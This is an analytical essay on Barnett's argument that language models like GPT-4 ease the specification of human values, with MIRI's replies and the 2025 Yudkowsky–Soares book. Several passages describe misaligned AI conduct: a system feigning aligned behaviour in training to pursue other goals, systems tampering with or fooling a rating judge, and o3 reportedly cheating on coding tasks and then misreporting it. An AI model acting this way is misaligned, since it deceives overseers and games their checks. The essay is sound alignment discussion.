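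The program in the example rates a description that somebody has to write, though, and the rating might be higher if the description left out the fact that nobody had agreed. Barnett acknowledged that GPT-4 gave its judgments only about text, and he expected later models to handle images and other kinds of input. A commenter worried that a robot would have many more opportunities than a chatbot to exploit small differences between its values and people's, so a function that was safe in a chatbot might be dangerous in a robot.

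### What MIRI's researchers had written

Much of Barnett's post concerns the past, and his best-known example is *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, Yudkowsky's 2007 story about the Outcome Pump. After describing the explosion, Yudkowsky considers how the man might improve his wish. If the man forbids explosions, his mother may fall from a second-storey window and break her neck. He would also need to decide whether to allow a rescue that kills the family dog or a convicted murderer, or destroys every surviving copy of a Bach fugue. Yudkowsky concludes that "There is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality."

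He also writes that a brain is not infinitely complicated, so all the judgments a person would make have a finite description, though not a short one. Barnett takes this passage to mean that the wish has to contain the judgments its owner would make, which are already in the owner's brain. On this reading, a function that judges as well as an ordinary person would be good enough.

In May 2024 Yudkowsky added a note to the top of *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, complaining that people were misrepresenting the story as proof that he had expected superintelligences to have trouble understanding or predicting human values. He wrote that the story was about the algorithmic complexity of human values, meaning the length of the shortest program that would reproduce them, and not about an AI at all. He says this complexity matters because it affects how much people must get a superintelligence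 to want.

The story's details support part of this. The pump has no mind, and it doesn't accept English, so the man has to define his goal with a photograph of his mother and a measure of distance.

But the same details support Barnett. The pump reliably brings about whatever the man enters, so he has no difficulty making it "care", and everything that goes wrong comes from the function he gave it. Yudkowsky said the example isn't about AI, which is true of the pump, but he used it again in his 2011 paper on friendly AI, where the trouble was a machine's utility function.

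Defenders of MIRI point to the end of the essay, where Yudkowsky writes that a safe genie must share the values that led someone to make the wish. They correctly take this to be about what the genie wants, but a genie that shared those values would have both the right function and the motivation to follow it, so the remark doesn't separate Barnett's two difficulties.

Barnett also quotes a 2016 paper on value learning by Nate Soares, another MIRI researcher. Soares wrote that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human "would be no easy task". Barnett replies that GPT-4 is already pretty good at extracting preferences from human data.

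Bensinger thought the two men were describing different tasks. As he reads the paper, Soares imagines programmers who look inside an AI, find a person's preferences within its model of that person, and connect them to the AI's goals. Legg had proposed something close to this in 2008. The connection also has to survive as the AI learns more. In Soares's example, programmers want a machine to make diamond and teach it to look for carbon atoms. Later the machine adopts a better theory of physics that contains only protons, neutrons and electrons. It no longer finds any carbon atoms and becomes indifferent between almost all outcomes. A machine that first pictures its owner as a person, and later as a cloud of particles, might lose track of the owner's preferences in the same way.

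The paper's abstract also supports Bensinger, since Soares says there that a machine able to understand its designers' intentions would not necessarily act on them. For some purposes, GPT-4 lets designers avoid the operation Soares described, because they can ask for a judgment without finding where the model stores it. GPT-4 does not show that anyone can carry out the operation itself.

A 2017 talk by Soares is more awkward for MIRI. He used the scene from *Fantasia* in which Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron and the broom floods the room. If the broom's function gives 1 point for a full cauldron and 0 otherwise, a broom that is 99% sure the cauldron is full will fetch another bucket to become 99.5% sure, because the function has no penalty for wet floors. Soares called the scene "pretty realistic" as fictional depictions of AI go. Barnett notes that Soares separated the part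 of a system that learns what to value from the part that maximizes it, and placed the critical work in both.

Bensinger, who had worked on MIRI's write-ups of the cauldron example, said that nobody there had meant it as a prediction about which systems could fill a cauldron. They had noticed that such a simple task was bizarrely hard to describe in mathematics without allowing some disastrous side effect, and they hoped somebody would be annoyed enough to find the right equations. He wrote that it would never have occurred to him to check whether a neural network could fill a bucket.

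A commenter wasn't satisfied, and recalled MIRI's researchers saying repeatedly that they didn't know how to make a general AI do a mundane task without its wanting to take over the world, yet GPT-4 routinely did mundane tasks. Bensinger replied that Soares had carefully limited the talk to systems clever enough to see, for instance, that a shutdown would lower their score. The talk does include those qualifications, but a listener who remembered only the broom example could easily have missed them, and Bensinger conceded that a different example might have caused less confusion.

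Barnett's best evidence comes from the Arbital page about fully updated deference. The page describes a function that takes a complete physical description of the universe and reports how much true value it contains, and says that having one "probably solves the whole problem". That would be a strange thing to write if obtaining the function had always seemed a minor part of the work. However, a function that finds the *true* value in an arrangement of particles does far more than a model that gives sensible opinions about a paragraph of English. Barnett answers that this standard is too high, because Yudkowsky has said elsewhere that he would settle for an AI that probably doesn't kill everyone.

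The quotations together show that MIRI's researchers treated value specification as hard and important, but not that they would have accepted the typed opinions of something like an average person as a solution.

### The replies from Yudkowsky, Soares and Bensinger

All three men answered in the comments, and Barnett complained that they had all taken him to mean that MIRI expected AI not to understand human values. Yudkowsky does begin his reply as if Barnett had meant this, writing that he had never, since 1996, thought it would be hard for a superintelligence to predict something as simple as what a person would give a thumbs-up.

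Yudkowsky then made an argument that does bear on Barnett's claim. Wishes have a lot of hidden complexity, he argued, so whatever people need to put into an AI's preferences has it too. Putting anything there is unreliable, and the more they have to put in, the more can go wrong. Getting the same content into the AI's predictions helps only a little. He compared it to having very smooth ball bearings when trying to build a perpetual motion machine.

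This addresses how hard the whole problem is, but not whether one part became easier. Barnett could agree with all of it and still say that designers now have something they lacked before.

Soares was less sure what Barnett was claiming. He guessed that it concerned questions such as what to do when Alice is in labour and your car has a flat tyre. He replied that the hard part of value specification had always been to single out concepts "robustly worth optimizing for", rather than to know that you should call an ambulance. Such concepts would still lead to good outcomes if a very powerful system pursued them as far as it could.

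Barnett thought this understated GPT-4's abilities, since it could discuss much subtler questions than Alice's tyre. He asked Soares to name something of this kind that people could do but models still could not do by 2028. Soares proposed training a model only on text written before 1990 and asking it what superintelligent machines should do. He did not expect the model to invent the indirect methods that people have since proposed, such as having the machine work out what humanity would want after much more thought. He warned that this only loosely tested the ability he had in mind.

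The exchange shows why GPT-4 impressed Barnett much more than Soares. Barnett's standard was the judgment of an ordinary person. Soares doubted that ordinary people could meet his own standard directly, so in his view a model that matched them had not met it either.

Bensinger returned to his 2013 argument that the world punishes an AI's false beliefs but not its bad preferences. A commenter objected that this depends on the training, since developers choose what to penalize and can penalize throwing coffee at people as easily as errors of fact. Bensinger answered with an AI that its makers want to produce diamonds. The AI may want to calculate the digits of pi, but make diamonds because it believes that doing what its makers want will let it calculate more of them. It makes just as many diamonds in training as an AI that loves diamonds, so training rewards both equally. The objection is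 still good for preferences that show in behaviour, including the preference for leaving people off drips, at least in a system that isn't hiding anything.

### A short program that asks what is good

One participant described the disagreement as being about how much information people have to supply, and Barnett accepted this as reasonably accurate. A bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question, so ten bits are enough to pick one goal out of 1,024. If describing human values takes an enormous number of bits, designers are very unlikely to hit on them by chance. But the description they have to supply can now be very short, because the model already contains the complexity and they can write a few lines of code that call GPT and ask it what is good.

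Somebody replied that "dial a random phone number and ask the person who answers" is a short instruction too, and nobody thinks it solves the problem. Another participant thought this was a bad analogy, because a stranger on the telephone doesn't know what the AI is doing, can't take in all the details, and is slower and less intelligent than the AI. A language model could be part of the system and have access to all its information.

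The telephone example does show that a short instruction to consult an adviser is only as useful as the adviser. Whether the instruction is followed also depends on the kind of system that receives it. Ordinary code that calls a model will do so every time it runs, but developers make today's most capable systems by training and don't write the resulting goals line by line. A researcher in the discussion suggested that what matters is how long a goal's description is for a system that already has a good model of the world. Among the goals that lead to good results in training, training may then favour the one with the shortest description for such a system.

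The next table invents two such lengths.

| Goal | Bits needed, given what the system already knows |
|---|---|
| Do what people would judge to be good | 40 |
| Do what will receive a high rating | 30 |

Both descriptions are tiny, but the good goal's is 10 bits longer. If training makes a goal half as likely for every extra bit, the system is 2^10, or about 1,000, times more likely to end up pursuing ratings than the good goal. If the lengths were swapped, the good goal would be more likely by the same factor. Nobody knows how to measure these lengths in a real system, so the argument from description length doesn't clearly favour either side. Still, being able to describe the right goal briefly doesn't give designers control over which goal a system learns.

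Barnett sketched how developers might use a model as a judge. They would train a more independent system to do tasks, have the judge rate the results, and reward the system for high ratings. He thought this general strategy had a better than even chance of working, provided that people also solved several other problems, including how to make the system actually pursue what the judge rewards. A commenter asked what exactly the system would pursue, and distinguished three possibilities.

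| What the system has learned to want | Would it tamper with the judge? | Would it use a text that fools the judge? |
|---|---|---|
| High ratings | Yes | Yes |
| The ratings a normally working judge would give | No | Yes |
| Results that are good for people | No | No |

Barnett meant the kind of system in the middle row. Such a system would not tamper with the judge, but if it found a harmful answer that the judge mistakenly rated highly, it would have every reason to give it. How much this matters depends on how many such mistakes the judge makes and how hard the system looks for them.

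### Looking for the highest rating

Choosing the plan that a judge rates highest can be unsafe even if the judge is almost always right. A judge might rate all but one plan in a million correctly, but give that one, a disaster, a higher score than any good plan. If a machine examines plans at random and carries out the one with the highest rating, its chance of choosing a disaster rises with the number of plans it examines.

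| Plans examined | Chance that at least one is a disaster with a top rating |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 1,000,000 | 63% |
| 10,000,000 | 99.995% |

The judge is equally accurate in every row. A more capable machine is more likely to find the mistake because it examines more plans or finds unusual ones more quickly, so Soares and others did not think that good answers to ordinary questions settled much. Soares compared this to a program that recognizes faces. The program may do very well on photographs, but the image it would score highest need not look like a face.

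A critic answered that modern image generators produce convincing faces because they don't maximize a face score. They learn what typical pictures are like and produce more like them. The critic is right about the generators, and the same approach would help here. A machine that proposes plans a sensible person might propose, and has the judge reject the bad ones, is much less risky than a machine that searches for the plan with the highest rating. The danger returns if developers then train the machine to get the highest ratings it can, which they have reasons to do.

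It is also uncertain what the ratings measure, because developers trained GPT-4 partly on human feedback, so its answers to moral questions are partly what people like to hear. These answers are usually good, but a system searching for the highest rating would look for the exceptions.

Barnett agreed that strange errors might appear if a very powerful system optimized a human-level specification to the extreme. He hoped that people would first have help from many AI systems that were about as capable as humans and shared human values.

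Someone who sympathized with him noticed that the standard had changed. The proponents now said that a superhuman system needed far better than human judgment, but their illustration had been a device that couldn't tell that a man wanted his mother alive. Another commenter replied with an updated illustration, in which a more capable machine might leave the mother in the building and simulate a cheerful telephone call from her. GPT-4 would surely judge this to be wrong if somebody described it accurately. It would make a mistake only if the call deceived it as well as the man.

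### Two senses of "human values"

A commenter who had read the whole discussion thought people were using "human values" in two senses. One is what people say when asked what they value and what they would do in various situations, and the other is what they would arrive at after much more knowledge, reflection and argument. Yudkowsky's "coherent extrapolated volition" is a proposal of the second kind. GPT-4 can report what people ordinarily say, but the commenter thought that working out where reflection would lead was about as hard as making new scientific discoveries, and far beyond GPT-4.

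In *Magical Categories*, Yudkowsky wrote that people have not yet imagined most of the borderline cases that the future will contain, and would have to argue them out. Even a complete record of existing opinion would therefore not include the conclusions they would reach.

Barnett granted that Yudkowsky's full ambition required the second sense. But Yudkowsky had also recommended starting with an AI for limited tasks, such as curing cancer without killing the patients. Such an AI needs much less moral knowledge, but on Arbital he had still rated building one "insanely difficult", compared with "impossibly difficult" for an AI that runs everything by itself. Barnett thought GPT-4 was real progress on describing such tasks, because it usually recognizes which side effects people would mind and can ask when a request is unclear.

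Yudkowsky wasn't encouraged by this. He thought a sane plan would not put a model's predictions of human moral talk in charge of a superintelligence. He would want to give the superintelligence concepts such as low impact or corrigibility, the disposition to accept correction. He said the training text doesn't contain these concepts because people don't hold them as values. A commenter pointed out that people do write about them, and that a model can explain corrigibility fairly well when asked. Both may be right, since a model can learn the concept from a few hundred essays without seeing many examples of people acting on it.

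The two senses hardly differ for the dopamine drip. Most people reject it when asked, and few philosophers expect that further reflection would lead humanity to force it on everyone. A function that captures ordinary opinion is enough to exclude the drip, the jars and the molecular smiley faces. The objection was always most convincing for these examples, and GPT-4 added evidence for it.

### Understanding came early

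Language models are stronger evidence for step 2 of the dumb-superintelligence objection than anything the objectors could cite in 2013. They also show that a machine can have this understanding long before it is powerful enough to take over. Bensinger admitted that he and Yudkowsky had not predicted that AI would have language ability like that of GPT-3 or GPT-4 before it could match people at science in general. Barnett found a 2010 comment in which Yudkowsky approved of the remark that controlling Earth's destiny is "only modestly harder than understanding a sentence in English". Someone who believed that would not expect designers to have much time to use a machine's understanding of English.

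Designers have had several years with language models that understand what people want. This weakens Bensinger's timing argument, which assumed that people would have to write the goal before anything else understood what they wanted. Some objectors had told him to solve language first and then build the more dangerous machine around it, and their order was closer to what happened than his.

Step 3 gets much less support, because a system's ability to describe a mismatch is no evidence that it will correct its goal. METR reported in June 2025 that OpenAI's o3 model had cheated on programming tasks and that, when researchers asked whether the user had intended this, it answered no all ten times. Barnett never claimed that GPT-4 established step 3, so people who cite his post to establish it are repeating the popular argument.

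Models have continued to improve at following what people mean. In January 2025, Sirdeshmukh, Deshpande and colleagues published *MultiChallenge*, a test of long conversations in which a model has to remember earlier instructions and use details mentioned in passing. The best model they tried scored 41.4%. That August, OpenAI reported a score of about 70% for GPT-5, but it used a different automatic grader, so the two figures are not strictly comparable. A model may fail such a test because it forgot something, misread it, or understood what was wanted and didn't do it, and the score doesn't show which.

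Developers can also adjust how literally a model takes its instructions, and some customers want a system that does exactly what they wrote. When OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025, it warned programmers that the model followed instructions more literally than earlier ones, which had been more inclined to guess what people intended. Nobody took this to mean that GPT-4.1 understood English less well. Whether a model acts on what people intend depends on its training as well as its understanding.

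### The argument in Yudkowsky and Soares's book

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (September 2025), Yudkowsky and Soares describe modern AI as grown rather than crafted. Training rewards behaviour, and many different drives can produce the same rewarded behaviour. They expect that a system made by anything like current methods would end up with a tangle of strange drives that happened to earn high rewards in training but would lead to different behaviour once the system had more power. They do not predict that the system would be confused about what people want.

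They compare this to the human taste for sugar. Natural selection favoured ancestors who liked sweet, energy-rich food, and their descendants invented artificial sweeteners, which taste sweet but supply almost no energy.

A critic of the book's reasoning has taken the objection beyond its popular version, pointing out that an AI trained on a vast amount of human writing has human concepts available while its preferences are forming. Our ancestors could not have adopted the goal of spreading their genes because they had no concept of a gene, and human tastes were already in place by the time biologists explained it. By contrast, a language model's first round of training exposes it to the ideas of honesty, consent and harm before developers begin to reward it for acting as an assistant.

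This is the most promising use of the evidence from language models, because it gives a reason to think that early understanding might affect what a system wants. The critic offered it only as possible counter-evidence and remained unsure. A system can have a concept without adopting it as a goal, and human writing contains many other concepts, including flattery, ambition and revenge. Developers can study empirically which of these training turns into goals, using systems that are still too weak to resist them.
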